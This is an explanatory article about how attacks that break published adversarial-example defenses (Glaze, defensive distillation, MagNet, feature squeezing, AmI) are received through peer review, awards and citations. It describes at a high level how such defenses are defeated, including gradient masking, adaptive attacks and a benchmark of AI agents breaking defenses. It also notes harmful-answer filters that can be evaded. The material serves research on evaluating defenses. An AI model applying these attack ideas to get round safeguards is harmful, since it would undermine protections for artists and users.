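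The judges compared copies made from protected art with copies made from unprotected art. If protection made no difference, they would prefer the copies from protected art half the time. For each of the three tools, they preferred them more than 40% of the time for the typical artist. Even with a standard training program and no attempt to get around Glaze, the rate was 30%, whereas the Glaze team's own evaluation had implied at most 10%.

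Hönig and colleagues notified the makers of all three tools before publishing. The Glaze team wrote its own version of the attack and published results confirming a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, but it found that the attack often spoiled the picture, especially faces and textured art. Hönig and colleagues then sent their code, and the Glaze team added an update acknowledging that this code produced better pictures than its own version. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the two implementations.

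The team also released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist this attack, and published sample pictures to show the improvement. Samples are weaker evidence than a user study, and the team said the attack's effect still varied a lot between artists. An international group later built another method, LightShed, that can bypass Glaze and a companion tool, according to the University of Cambridge.

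Researchers still disagree about whether artists should use a tool that somebody will eventually break. The Glaze team compares the tool to antivirus software, which is useful despite its failures, and expects artists to update it and treat their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues object that a forger may already have saved the old copies, and that false confidence could lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team concedes the point about old copies on its website. Further attacks cannot settle the rest of the dispute, because it depends on how much artists gain from protection that lasts a year or two.

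### The cases that attackers chose to report

Carlini co-wrote the attack in all five of these cases, and Tramèr in three. The times therefore come from a few very practiced people, and none of the reports shows how long a newcomer would take. The defenders overlap too, since four of the honeypot defense's six authors also worked on Glaze.

Carlini also chose which cases to describe in detail. The honeypot recording was a teaching exercise, and the Sabre post was a last resort after months of frustration. By Carlini's account, the usual practice is to write a short paper about a break and move on. A typical case probably involves a less cooperative team than the honeypot defense had and a shorter argument than Sabre's.

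In 2024 Carlini wrote of having spent nearly a quarter of a lifetime breaking defenses. At two and a half hours each, the roughly 40 breaks Carlini had claimed by then would take about 100 hours, less than three working weeks. Carlini was presumably counting the years since 2016 rather than hours worked, so the remark is no better a measure of labor than the recording. Any estimate for the whole field has to allow for the wide range between these two figures.

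Any estimate of the work involved also has to allow for failed attempts, because all five reports describe attacks that eventually worked. A researcher who spends a month on a defense and gives up has no break to report, and nobody has published a recording of such an attempt.

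## Peer reviews and awards: what formal credit a break earns

Conference papers and prizes are the main formal credit in machine learning, and citations are a less formal kind. Conferences have published, and even given prizes to, papers that break many defenses and explain what went wrong. A break of a single defense usually remains a preprint, posted online without peer review. Some attackers say that breaking a defense earns little credit, which is about half true.

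### Reviews of the thirteen-defense study

NeurIPS has published the reviews of the 2020 study that broke thirteen defenses. All three reviewers thought the experiments were sound, but they disagreed about how much the paper added.

The third reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues called the testing of defenses a "burning issue" and liked that the authors had checked their attacks with the teams behind the defenses. The reviewer's main doubt was about the paper's significance. Earlier publications had already given advice on testing and shown defenses failing against stronger attacks than their authors had tried. Known techniques, such as the gradient tricks from the 2018 ICLR study or a better-tuned standard attack, had also been enough to break most of the thirteen defenses. The reviewer concluded that the "technical part is not novel".

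The same reviewer suggested covering only a few defenses in the main text, perhaps those that had needed a new idea, but conceded that reporting everything might suit a technical report. Covering fewer defenses would have left room for fuller explanations, which the first reviewer also wanted, but it would have made the best evidence, that all thirteen defenses were broken, less prominent.

The second reviewer, who mentioned a long record of publishing in security, called the paper important because it showed how poor many accepted defense papers were. This reviewer mainly wanted the paper to state more precisely what the adversary could see in each attack. The first reviewer asked whether the lessons could be built into an automated attack that everyone could run.

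In their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, the authors called their reliance on existing techniques "a strength rather than a weakness". New techniques, they argued, would have suggested that researchers had lacked the tools to test their defenses properly. In their view, the teams had used well-known tools badly, and more tools would not fix that. On automation, the authors pointed out that AutoAttack left one of the thirteen defenses with 19% accuracy, while their own attack reduced that to 0%.

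I find the reply convincing, but it also helps explain why this work is hard to reward. An attacker who needs a new technique to break a defense can publish that technique, whereas a break that uses an old one reflects worse on the defense but is less original as research. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini argued that it is important to show people how easy attacks are because those who already know won't write papers about it.

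According to the meta-review explaining the decision, the original reviews of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues were mixed, with concerns about the choice of defenses and the analysis of the results. After the reply and several rounds of discussion, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper was valuable though imperfect, and NeurIPS accepted it. Someone who had used the same techniques to break only one defense would have faced the same objection about novelty and had much less to say in reply.

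### The papers that won prizes

In 2018, ICML gave one of its two best-paper awards to Athalye and colleagues' study of nine ICLR defenses. They had traced the failures to a general flaw, gradient masking, and given other researchers techniques for getting around it. The award also gave the authors a second talk at the conference, which Carlini devoted to advice on testing defenses. The nine-author guide of 2019 grew out of that advice.

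The other prize went to a paper that broke only one defense. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that defensive distillation adds little robustness, although it had seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. IEEE (2017), the engineering society that runs the S&P conference, lists the paper as winner of that year's Distinguished Student Paper Award.

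This is at most a partial exception, because the paper also introduced new attacks for use on any network. Five years later, in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) credited the paper with basing attacks on gradients, helping to standardize the measures of distance, comparing its attacks thoroughly with earlier ones, and explaining the subject well to security researchers, but he did not list breaking distillation among the things it got right.

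The paper had also been rejected once, by Euro S&P, before it won its award. Carlini and Wagner had meant to send it to a workshop because the attack was so simple, but a postponed deadline led them to try Euro S&P, a more respected venue. One reviewer there told them to submit to a machine-learning conference instead. The final reviews included the complaints "no real insights" and "limited novelty". Only Carlini's account of these reviews is public, and he regrets not saving the first two. He attributes the paper's later success mostly to luck. Two security conferences reached opposite decisions on much the same work within a year, which is a reason not to read too much into any one set of reviews, including those from NeurIPS.

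Carlini's home page mentions six best-paper awards for attack work, and only these two were for breaking adversarial-example defenses. The other four winning papers, named in the Wikipedia article *Nicholas Carlini*, date from 2021 to 2024 and deal with corrupting training data, auditing privacy guarantees, copying part of a commercial language model, and using public data in private training. The thirteen-defense study is not among the six. Carlini has broken more defenses than anyone else, but the later awards were for other work. One likely reason is that by 2020 few people were surprised when another group of defenses failed.

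### Where breaks of single defenses appeared

dblp's *Nicholas Carlini*, a page in a catalog of computer-science publications, shows where each of Carlini's papers appeared. Besides the distillation paper, there are four breaks of single adversarial-example defenses from 2020 or later. Their targets were the honeypot defense, AI-Guardian (another image defense), Sabre, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble. None of the four had become a conference paper by October 2025. The tally is therefore one conference paper out of five, and that one also introduced general attacks. CCS had accepted the honeypot defense and S&P had accepted Sabre, so in these two cases the defense earned its authors a paper at a leading conference and the break did not.

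The catalog doesn't record rejections, so it doesn't show whether the conferences turned these breaks down or Carlini never submitted them. In the 2022 retrospective, Carlini admits to having largely stopped writing papers that don't seem important, because people expect important ones after an early success. The tally also leaves out single-defense breaks that Carlini did not co-write, such as Brendel and Bethge's comment and the MIT paper on logit pairing.

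Leading attackers believe that conferences would not value papers that break a single defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break published defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write that academics usually don't regard the break of one defense as a "research contribution". They say published attack papers tend to identify new failure modes that break many defenses at once. They offer no rejection figures or survey to support this, and they were mainly arguing that defenses are easier to break than ordinary security systems. But two of the five authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had by then published breaks both at conferences and as preprints, so they had experienced both outcomes. *Carlini, Nicholas*, a page in the ML Anthology catalog, lists *AutoAdvExBench*, which turned dozens of defenses into a test for AI agents, as an ICML paper. By their own account,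 a break of any one of those defenses would not have earned them a conference paper.

Breaking several defenses helps a paper earn formal credit, but it has not always been enough. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet and two other defenses is a preprint, and their paper on ten detectors appeared at a workshop. But dblp lists the 2021 paper on evading several detectors, which introduced a new attack method, as an ICLR paper. ICLR also accepted the study of Glaze and two similar tools. That study needed no sophisticated technique, but it reached a general conclusion about whether such tools can protect artists.

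The attacks on InstaHide and NeuraCrypt make a closer comparison. Both privacy schemes are meant to disguise data so that other people can train a model on it without seeing the originals. In 2021 S&P published an attack on InstaHide with a general question as its title, *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* Six of its eight authors also attacked NeuraCrypt that year, in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, which remained a preprint. This is only one pair, and the NeuraCrypt attack would have seemed less original anyway because it came second. But the difference is consistent with the awards, which also went to papers whose lessons applied beyond the schemes they attacked.

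### The surplus of attack papers

Security conferences publish many more attacks than defenses, which seems to contradict the idea that attackers get little credit. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) labeled the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security as attacks, defenses or neither. Among those published at security venues, attacks outnumbered defenses by 189 to 90. Across all venues, including preprints, there were 644 attacks and 518 defenses.

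Zhang argues that researchers get more reward for finding weaknesses than for repairing them. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, but people expect a defense to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Writing a defense paper is also riskier, because someone may break the defense later.

We may not learn much about breaks from this, even if it is all true, because Zhang counted a much broader category. Zhang labeled a paper an attack if its main contribution was to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. That includes copying a neural network by taking physical measurements of the chip it runs on, and working out whether a particular person's records were in a model's training data. Neither requires a published defense to attack. Zhang also counted tools that hide people from face recognition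 as attacks, since they work by defeating the recognition system. By the same reasoning, Glaze might count as an attack rather than a defense.

The overall ratio of attacks to defenses also depends heavily on which review articles Zhang included. If a paper counts once for each article that cites it, the 16 articles cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 attacks per defense. Leaving out one article on attacks by adversaries who cannot see inside the model, which cites 172 attacks and five defenses, would lower the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out an article on mathematically proven defenses instead, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, would raise it to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that the sample reflects how review articles present the field and does not directly measure everything researchers publish.

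The surplus of attack papers over defense papers disappears at the main machine-learning conferences. Zhang found 0.82 attack papers for each defense paper at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. All thirteen defenses in the 2020 study came from these three conferences, which are also the natural places to publish a break of such a defense.

Zhang's explanation of novelty is more relevant to breaks than the counts are. Zhang says attackers can often claim a contribution by applying a known technique to a new target. The third NeurIPS reviewer treated nearly the same thing as a weakness. The two views are compatible if novelty depends on surprise. The first successful attack on a new kind of product tells readers something they did not know, but after dozens of broken defenses most readers expect the next one to fail too.

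A direct test would compare acceptance rates for break papers and defense papers. Zhang's data do not allow this comparison because they include no rejected submissions, except any that appeared elsewhere and were cited.

### Whether refutations have a venue

Critics elsewhere in machine learning report similar trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues, who want conferences to set up a track for refutations and critiques, say that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under attack, and therefore to its refutation, and occasionally have ties to that work. One researcher sent a critique to TMLR, a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. Another found that a team had compared its new training method with a poorly tuned rival, but he reported this only on Twitter because he thought the research community would not value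 a paper about it.

ICML named a paper on private training an outstanding paper of 2022. Carlini and two colleagues replied that its method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the result the proof was supposed to establish. dblp lists their reply only as a preprint.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because there is little peer-reviewed evidence. They also mention critiques that did well, including an award-winning 2021 NeurIPS paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It concluded that many of the new methods were not the improvements they were claimed to be. As with adversarial defenses, the award went to a critique of a whole line of work.

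NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track. Even if a conference adopted it, someone who had broken one more defense might not benefit, because reviewers would consider how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding. A break of a little-known defense would score badly on both.

By late 2026 NeurIPS had not created the proposed track, but it had opened two partial alternatives. One is the reproducibility track. When NeurIPS announced it, it acknowledged that the usual standard of novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies, and said that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. But papers must first be accepted by TMLR, and NeurIPS does not include them in its own proceedings. They must also study work published since 2025 in a leading machine-learning conference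 or journal. A break of Sabre would not qualify, because Sabre appeared in 2024 and at a security conference.

The other is the Evaluations and Datasets track, which suits breaks better. It was called Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026, when NeurIPS renamed it to reflect a wider scope. The track now invites audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, as well as negative results and critical analyses. A break is in effect a stress test of an earlier evaluation, so attackers can now submit one without claiming a new technique. Submissions need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work, and accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers.

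Papers that break defenses may still need to break more than one. NeurIPS (2026), in its answers to authors' questions, welcomes negative results in this track as long as they "bring new insights". A reviewer could easily decide that another failure caused by gradient masking brings none. The first papers chosen under the new rules are scheduled for the Sydney meeting, which begins on December 6, 2026, so it is too early to say how breaks will fare.

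## Citation counts: broken defenses compared with the papers that broke them

Researchers have kept citing some well-known defenses long after attackers broke them, in three cases more than a thousand times each. The paper that broke defensive distillation has nearly three times as many citations as the defense. But that paper also introduced general-purpose attacks, and most of the papers that cite it don't cite distillation.

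Nobody appears to have published a count of citations to adversarial defenses before and after their breaks. The closest is Zhang's tally of the attack and defense papers that review articles cite. Besides the 16 articles behind the figures in the previous section, Zhang examined 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. Those 15 cited an average of 2.15 attack papers for each defense paper. The tally does not separate broken defenses from unbroken ones, so it can't show how a break affects a defense's citations.

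Zhang guesses that attack papers may keep their prestige because readers treat a newly found weakness as a lasting insight, even when the particular attack goes out of date, while they see defenses as temporary repairs. If so, researchers should lose interest in a defense once somebody has broken it, and citation counts can partly show whether they do.

### Counts for the best-known papers

TU Berlin's *Security Papers from the 2010s* lists the ten most cited papers from each year's leading security conferences, using counts from Google Scholar. Three broken defenses against adversarial examples are on these lists: distillation, MagNet and feature squeezing. Feature squeezing compares a network's output for a picture with its output for simplified versions of it, and rejects the picture if the outputs differ too much. It was one of the two published defenses that He and colleagues broke in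 June 2017.

All the figures in the table come from these lists. The table includes two papers for comparison. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, led by Nicolas Papernot, who also led the distillation paper, introduced an attack but was not written to break a defense. The other paper, by Lécuyer and colleagues, proposed a defense with a mathematical proof. The last column compares each paper with the average paper from the same year at the conferences in the ranking.

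| Paper and year of publication | Kind | Broken | Citations | Date of count | Times the year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (2016) | Defense | Aug 2016 | 4,206 | Jul 2025 | 24 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation (2017) | Break paper with new attacks | | 11,403 | Jun 2025 | 73 |
| MagNet (2017) | Defense | Nov 2017 | 1,556 | May 2025 | 10 |
| Feature squeezing (2018) | Defense | Jun 2017 | 2,403 | Jul 2025 | 18 |
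| *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016) | Attack paper | | 5,452 | Jul 2025 | 31 |
| *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019) | Defense with a proof | No | 1,224 | Jul 2025 | 11 |

The table includes only papers that reached a top ten for citations, so a defense that everyone stopped citing after its break would not appear. It shows that a broken defense can remain heavily cited, but not how often this happens. It omits the defenses in the 2018 ICLR study because the ranking covers only security conferences, and the honeypot defense because it came out after the 2010s.

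The ranking also omits the attack on MagNet, which was a preprint, and the attack on feature squeezing, which was a workshop paper. Distillation is therefore the only defense in the table that can be compared with the paper that broke it. If the ranking covered preprints, MagNet might well appear far ahead of the paper that broke it.

Counts also vary a lot between sources. Crossref, a registry to which publishers report their papers' references, showed 762 citations to MagNet in June 2026, about half of Google Scholar's figure from a year earlier. Google Scholar searches more widely and picks up many preprints and theses. Comparing a defense's count from one source with the count from the other for the paper that broke it would be a mistake.

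More recent figures from the ranking are not available. Konrad Rieck's *Influential Security Papers* (2025), the main page of the same project, announced that the service would end in September 2025 because Google had started blocking automated access to Google Scholar.

### Citations before and after the break

The ranking gives only total citations. Yearly counts would show directly whether citations to a defense fell after it was broken, but the papers' dates are enough to show that most of the citations came after the break.

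Papernot, McDaniel, Wu and colleagues posted *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* on November 14, 2015. They reported that, on one network, distillation increased the number of input features an adversary had to change by about 800%. Carlini and Wagner posted their attack on August 16, 2016, so the distillation paper had only nine months to collect citations before they broke the defense.

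The attack paper's recent citation rate gives a generous upper limit on distillation's citations in those nine months. That paper, the most cited in Rieck's ranking of security papers since 1980, had 9,843 citations in September 2024, according to *Top-100 Security Papers*, and 11,403 in June 2025, a gain of 1,560 in nine months. If distillation had attracted citations that fast from the day it appeared, it would have had about 1,560, or 37% of its 2025 total, when Carlini and Wagner posted their attack. Even then, 63% of its citations would have come after the attack. The true share must be much higher, because few people worked on adversarial examples in 2016 and a new preprint could not have attracted citations nearly that fast.

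The other two defenses were broken even sooner. Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in the year it was published, and He et al. broke feature squeezing before it appeared at its conference, so nearly all the citations to both must date from after the breaks.

This is evidence against the idea that researchers lose interest in a broken defense, but it doesn't show that the breaks had no effect. Distillation might have had 8,000 citations by now if nobody had broken it. The proven defense in the table gives a rough idea of how often an unbroken one is cited. It has 11 times the average for its year, which puts it between MagNet and feature squeezing. But one paper is a very weak control group, and it was a different kind of defense from the others.

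Citations to the attack on distillation show no sign of slowing either. *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* lists 10,260 for December 2024, so the attack paper gained about 140 citations a month that autumn and about 190 a month over the next half-year. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it gained about as many citations as MagNet had in nearly eight years.

### What people cite these papers for

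Carlini and Wagner wrote in their abstract that they hoped others would use their attacks as a benchmark for future defenses. Many did, which gave them a reason to cite the paper even if they weren't interested in distillation.

Even if all 4,206 papers citing distillation also cited the attack, about 7,200 papers, or 63% of those citing the attack, would not cite distillation. A paper that cites the attack for breaking distillation would normally cite distillation too, so most of the attack's citations are probably for its attack methods or for general background on adversarial examples.

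Papernot's papers show the same pattern. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* came out in the same year as the distillation paper, with several of the same authors, and has about 1,250 more citations. It broke no one's defense, but it presented an attack that other researchers can run on their own models. Someone who breaks one more defense with existing methods has no such tool to offer, and should not expect as many citations as Carlini and Wagner.

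A broken defense's citation count is harder to interpret because it includes critical citations as well as favorable ones. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) cites distillation as a defense that researchers have since attacked, and cites MagNet to support the point that defenses offer limited protection from a determined attacker.

Broken defenses can also gain citations when later authors follow good practice. In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues tell authors to find earlier defenses similar to their own, check which attacks worked on them, and report the accuracy of those defenses under the strongest known attacks instead of repeating the original figures.

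A famous break may even increase citations to its target. The attack on distillation made its failure widely known, and papers that describe that failure have to cite distillation. As an invented example, if one in five of the papers citing the attack also cited distillation for this reason, they would account for about 2,280 citations, more than half of distillation's total. Nobody seems to have published the real proportion. MagNet and feature squeezing probably gained fewer citations this way, since neither break became a standard reference.

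Studies of other fields suggest that openly critical citations are uncommon. In *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched 145 million citing sentences from Elsevier's journals for signs of disagreement, such as the words "controversy" and "no consensus". They checked samples by hand and kept only the searches that were right at least 80% of the time. Those searches found disagreement in 0.31% of all citing sentences and 0.06% of those in mathematics and computer science. The paper also cites two studies that used different methods and found higher rates, 2.4% for "negative" references and 0.8% for "disputing" ones.

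The 0.06% rate is probably much too low for broken defenses. To avoid false alarms, Lamers and colleagues chose searches that would miss many disagreements, and the journals they searched don't include the conferences where most of this work appears. Their search would also have missed the 2025 sentence about distillation, because its wording, that the defense "has subsequently been attacked", contains none of their signal words. Finding the rate for broken defenses requires reading the papers that cite them.

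### Criticized papers in other sciences

Some journals publish short comments that criticize their own recent papers. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) compared papers that drew such comments with papers that did not, in thirteen leading publications. The criticized papers had more citations on average. Only 3% of the papers in *Physical Review Letters* drew a comment, but the five most cited of those criticized papers were all among the journal's sixteen most cited papers. In *Physical Review D*, 15% of criticized papers were in the top 5% by citations.

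Radicchi could not tell whether comments attract citations or highly cited papers attract comments. In *Physical Review Letters*, the average comment appeared 13.5 months after the paper it addressed, too soon to compare the paper's citations before and after the comment. Radicchi thinks scientists recognize important papers early and examine them more closely, although a public dispute may also bring attention. In a preliminary analysis, Lamers and colleagues found no extra citations in the years just after a disagreement.

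Any comparison of broken and unbroken defenses has the same problem. Attackers tend to choose prominent targets, as the team that tested graph defenses did, so the broken defenses would have more citations even if the breaks had no effect on them.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, dealt with this by matching criticized papers with similar uncriticized ones. They collected 3,144 critical letters about 2,788 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the journals of the American Physical Society. For most of these papers, they found an uncriticized paper in the same journal and field, of about the same age, that had nearly the same number of citations when the letter appeared.

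They then measured how much each paper's citations grew in the three years after the letter appeared. A paper that went from 10 citations to 40 has a growth ratio of 4. Comparing ratios accounts for differences that the matching missed, such as how active a research topic is.

In *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in citation growth between criticized papers and their matches. In the other physics journals, taken together, criticized papers gained slightly more citations than their matches. That difference was barely significant, and would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Criticism also had no clear effect on the lead authors' later output or citations.

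This is much better evidence than a comparison of raw counts, but it can't rule out a small loss of citations. Some of the letters may not have been real criticism. The researchers read a sample from each of the three general journals and judged most of the letters valid, but the share in *PNAS* was only 65%. Including letters that criticize nothing would make any effect look smaller. Criticized papers may also be more provocative than their matches, which could attract enough extra citations to hide a loss.

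Letters published in the same year as their target may be an exception. In *Nature*, *Science* and *Physical Review Letters*, citations to the targets of these letters tended to grow less than expected, though Chen and colleagues say this may be noise and needs further study. Attackers often break defenses that quickly, so if early criticism does reduce citations, the results for all letters together would understate the effect of a typical break.

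Chen and colleagues think the letters had little effect because few people saw them. For targets in the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited the target in the first years after a letter also cited the letter. The rate was about 15% for targets in the physics journals, and both rates then fell. These figures exclude self-citations and the targets' published replies.

Papers that cited both the target and the letter criticizing it tended to be closer to the target's subject. Chen and colleagues ranked all the papers citing a target by how similar their titles were to the target's. For *Nature*, papers that also cited the letter averaged the 59th percentile, where 50 would mean no relationship. The researchers infer that specialists noticed the letters more often, while people from other fields cited the original without knowing about the criticism. They had no data on who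 had read the letters, so some of those people may have seen the letter and thought it irrelevant to their work.

It is unclear whether breaks are more or less visible than these letters. A letter appears in the same journal as its target, whereas a break is often a preprint with no formal connection to the defense. But an attack that reduces a defense's accuracy to 0% is harder to dispute than a letter, which often questions a method or an interpretation. Many people who cite a defense also work on adversarial examples, and specialists seem the most likely readers to know about criticism.

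A co-citation would also be weaker evidence that a researcher knew about a break if the breaking paper introduced a new attack, as Carlini and Wagner's did, than if it introduced none, as with the break of MagNet. A researcher might cite distillation in a list of earlier defenses and, a few pages later, cite Carlini and Wagner's paper for the attack used in an experiment. That would count as a co-citation even if the researcher never mentions that the attack broke distillation.

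Suitable pairs would be hard to find if the matched study were repeated with adversarial defenses. Chen and colleagues required at least five citations before the letter, and some defenses are broken before they have that many. The comparison papers would have to be unbroken defenses, most of which have never faced a serious attack. The publication record contains only 57 broken defenses, compared with 2,788 criticized papers in the matched study. Citation counts vary so much among defenses that a study of this size could detect only a large effect.

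### A critique with 2% of the citations

The closest published comparison within adversarial machine learning is between *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) and a critique of it by Preetum Nakkiran, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which the online journal Distill published later that year. The original paper did not propose a defense. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the critique has just 2% as many citations as the original. They blame the venue, since Distill was respected and peer-reviewed but less visible than the large conferences.

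The 2019 dispute was about how to explain adversarial examples, and nobody claimed that a defense had failed. Its citation gap looks very large next to distillation, whose break paper has 2.71 times as many citations as its target, but the two cases are not directly comparable.

In the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues argued that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what a picture shows. A classifier learns these patterns, and an adversary can fool it by changing them. To test this, they altered pictures so that a classifier put them in the wrong category, then labeled each picture with that category. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now took for a cat was labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The training labels looked wrong to people, so the network must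 have learned something useful from the faint changes.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one classifier but carry no useful information for training another, so they look like plain errors in the first. This result and that of Ilyas and colleagues can both be true, because some adversarial examples may depend on real patterns and others may not. The disagreement is about how much of the phenomenon their explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a page of online reading notes, describes being convinced that Ilyas and colleagues had found such patterns and that these carry over to ordinary data, and only afterwards coming across a long discussion of the paper by several authors, with a reply.

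Researchers can therefore cite the original experiment without mentioning the critique. By contrast, anyone who repeats a broken defense's reported accuracy without citing the break passes on an error. The citation count for Nakkiran's critique may also be low partly because it was one of several comments in that discussion, and some researchers may have cited another part of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also mention Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, where the doubts concern the results themselves. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. The evidence was scattered across online comments for years until Raff and Farris pieced it together in 2023. Before then, even a researcher who had heard of the problem would have had no paper to cite for it, whereas the attacks on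 distillation, MagNet and feature squeezing were all available as papers within about a year of the defenses.

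## Later papers: broken defenses as baselines, and the record of corrections

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still credits defensive distillation with reducing the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5%, although Carlini and Wagner had broken it more than eight years earlier.

Researchers may copy a broken defense's old figure, mention the defense as a warning, test a new attack on it, or run a strong attack on it again and use it as a baseline for their own defense. Only copying a refuted figure tells readers something false. Nobody seems to have counted how often each use occurs in a proper sample of later papers, so the examples here show that all four happen but not how common they are.

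### Warnings and practice targets

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the many broken defenses have made machine-learning researchers too skeptical of new ones. They say that reviewers often suspect authors of testing a defense badly, even without evidence, and often reject the paper because the review period is too short for the extra tests that would satisfy them. Eykholt and colleagues also object that the usual tests give the adversary full access to the model, which they consider unrealistic for most deployed systems.

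This is their impression of how reviewers treat papers that propose a defense. A survey doesn't propose one, so its reviewers have less reason to ask whether each old result still holds.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, use the history of image defenses to warn about language models. A decade of work has not solved even the simple problem of small changes to images, and they expect the newer problems to be harder. They report that the original tests of some language-model defenses overstated how robust those defenses were. They discuss defenses that randomly alter prompts before the model reads them, as SmoothLLM does, but do not say whether SmoothLLM's original tests overstated its robustness.

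Broken defenses also make good test cases. AutoAdvExBench, the test of AI agents by Carlini and colleagues, includes distillation, feature squeezing, MagNet and adversarial logit pairing. People have already broken these four, so an agent that fails on one has missed an attack that exists. If an agent fails on an unbroken defense, the defense might be robust.

### Testing a broken defense again

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-tested AmI, a detector for face-recognition networks presented in a NeurIPS 2018 spotlight paper. AmI finds the neurons that respond to features people recognize, such as eyes and noses. It strengthens those neurons, weakens the others, and rejects the picture if the network's prediction changes. Carlini published an attack on AmI in 2019.

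AmI's designers reported detecting between 85% and 98% of adversarial images in six tests. With the default settings, Ma and Ye detected between 19% and 66%. They could match the original figures exactly, but only by changing one strengthening parameter from its default of 60 to a value between 8 and 19, depending on the attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune the detector this way.

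Ma and Ye then generated new pictures with Carlini's published code. At the default setting, AmI missed three that had fooled the network. When they lowered the parameter to 5, AmI caught all three, which they describe as a 100% detection rate. But it also rejected 4,948 pictures that had not fooled the network, or 92% of such pictures in that test. Ma and Ye criticize AmI's designers for overlooking false alarms, and their own count of them is the best evidence that tuning does not fix the detector.

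A broken defense is still an easy baseline to beat, even after a careful re-test. One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 7.4% under the best known attack, compared with 44% for Mądry's version of adversarial training, published in 2018.

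A new defense that scores 30% would be four times as robust as k-winners-take-all but much less robust than a method from 2018. If its authors compared it only with k-winners-take-all, readers would overestimate it even if every figure in the paper were correct.

Re-testing is harder for language models. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update many of these models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to test the version used in the original paper. Researchers also often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defense filters answers with a similar judge, it can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that both judges miss. A team that can't repeat the old test properly may have to copy the published score.

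### Copying the original figures

Copying a broken defense's published figure makes that defense look too strong. A new defense will then look worse unless its own tests were just as weak, in which case both figures are too high and the comparison means very little.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues list a "best performance" for each defense in their survey. The table shows five of these entries next to the results of attacks described in earlier sections.

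| Defense | Entry in the 2025 survey | What attackers had found |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95.8% on MNIST | It adds little robustness (2016) |
| Feature squeezing | 97% on MNIST | An adaptive attack defeats it (2017) |
| MagNet | 94% on MNIST | At least 99% of attack pictures fool it (2017) |
| High-level representation guided denoiser | 72.2% on ImageNet | Accuracy falls to 0% (2018) |
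| Honeypots | "Rejects Adversarial samples" | The basic version does worse than guessing (2020) |

The survey's table lists the attacks without explaining what each percentage measures. For distillation it lists two, both older than Carlini and Wagner's. The figures may therefore be right for the attacks listed, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues caution that many defenses resist only particular types of attack. But a real adversary can choose a different attack, and a practitioner who picked a defense from this table would not learn that better attacks exist.

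The survey's explanation of why distillation works is also out of date. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the improvement to gradients that are smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, but gradients that small are a sign of gradient masking rather than robustness. A caption in the survey describes distillation as effective against white-box attacks, the setting in which Carlini and Wagner defeated it.

The survey does cite Carlini and Wagner's attack as one of several well-known methods, but its entry on distillation doesn't mention that this attack defeated the defense. The entries on the other four defenses don't mention their breaks either. Anyone counting co-citations would take this survey as a sign that its authors knew about the break of distillation. They do note that stronger attacks have since lowered the accuracy of at least one method, a form of adversarial training that uses several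 models.

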